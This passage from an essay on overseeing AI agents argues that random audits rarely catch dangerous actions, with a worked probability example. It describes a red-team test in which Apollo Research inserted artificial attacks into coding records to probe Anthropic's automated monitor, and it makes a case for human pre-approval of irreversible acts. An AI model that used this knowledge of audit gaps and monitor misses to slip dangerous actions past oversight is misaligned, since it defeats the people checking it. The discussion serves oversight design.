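Independent auditors could review those longer chains of actions afterwards. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and wants nuclear-armed states to report regularly on their use of AI and accept independent audits. Audits of AI agents would be easier to arrange than audits of nuclear command, because fewer of the records are military secrets.

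But random checks would not be enough. Suppose an agent takes 20,000 actions a week, 20 of them dangerous, and an auditor reads a random 200. Each dangerous action has a 1 percent chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰). Auditors would do better to concentrate on risky kinds of action and to test the safeguards by attacking them. Apollo Research, a British company that Anthropic hired, tested Anthropic's automated check by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic improved the check in response, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The share of attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent.

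Apollo worked for the company it was testing, which is a weaker check than an audit by someone who answers to a regulator and can publish bad results. Even a fully independent audit comes too late for an irreversible act. A bank can repay a customer when an audit finds a mistake, but nobody can undo an air strike on a school. An organisation that can correct fewer of its mistakes should therefore put more of its decisions on the list that a person must approve first.
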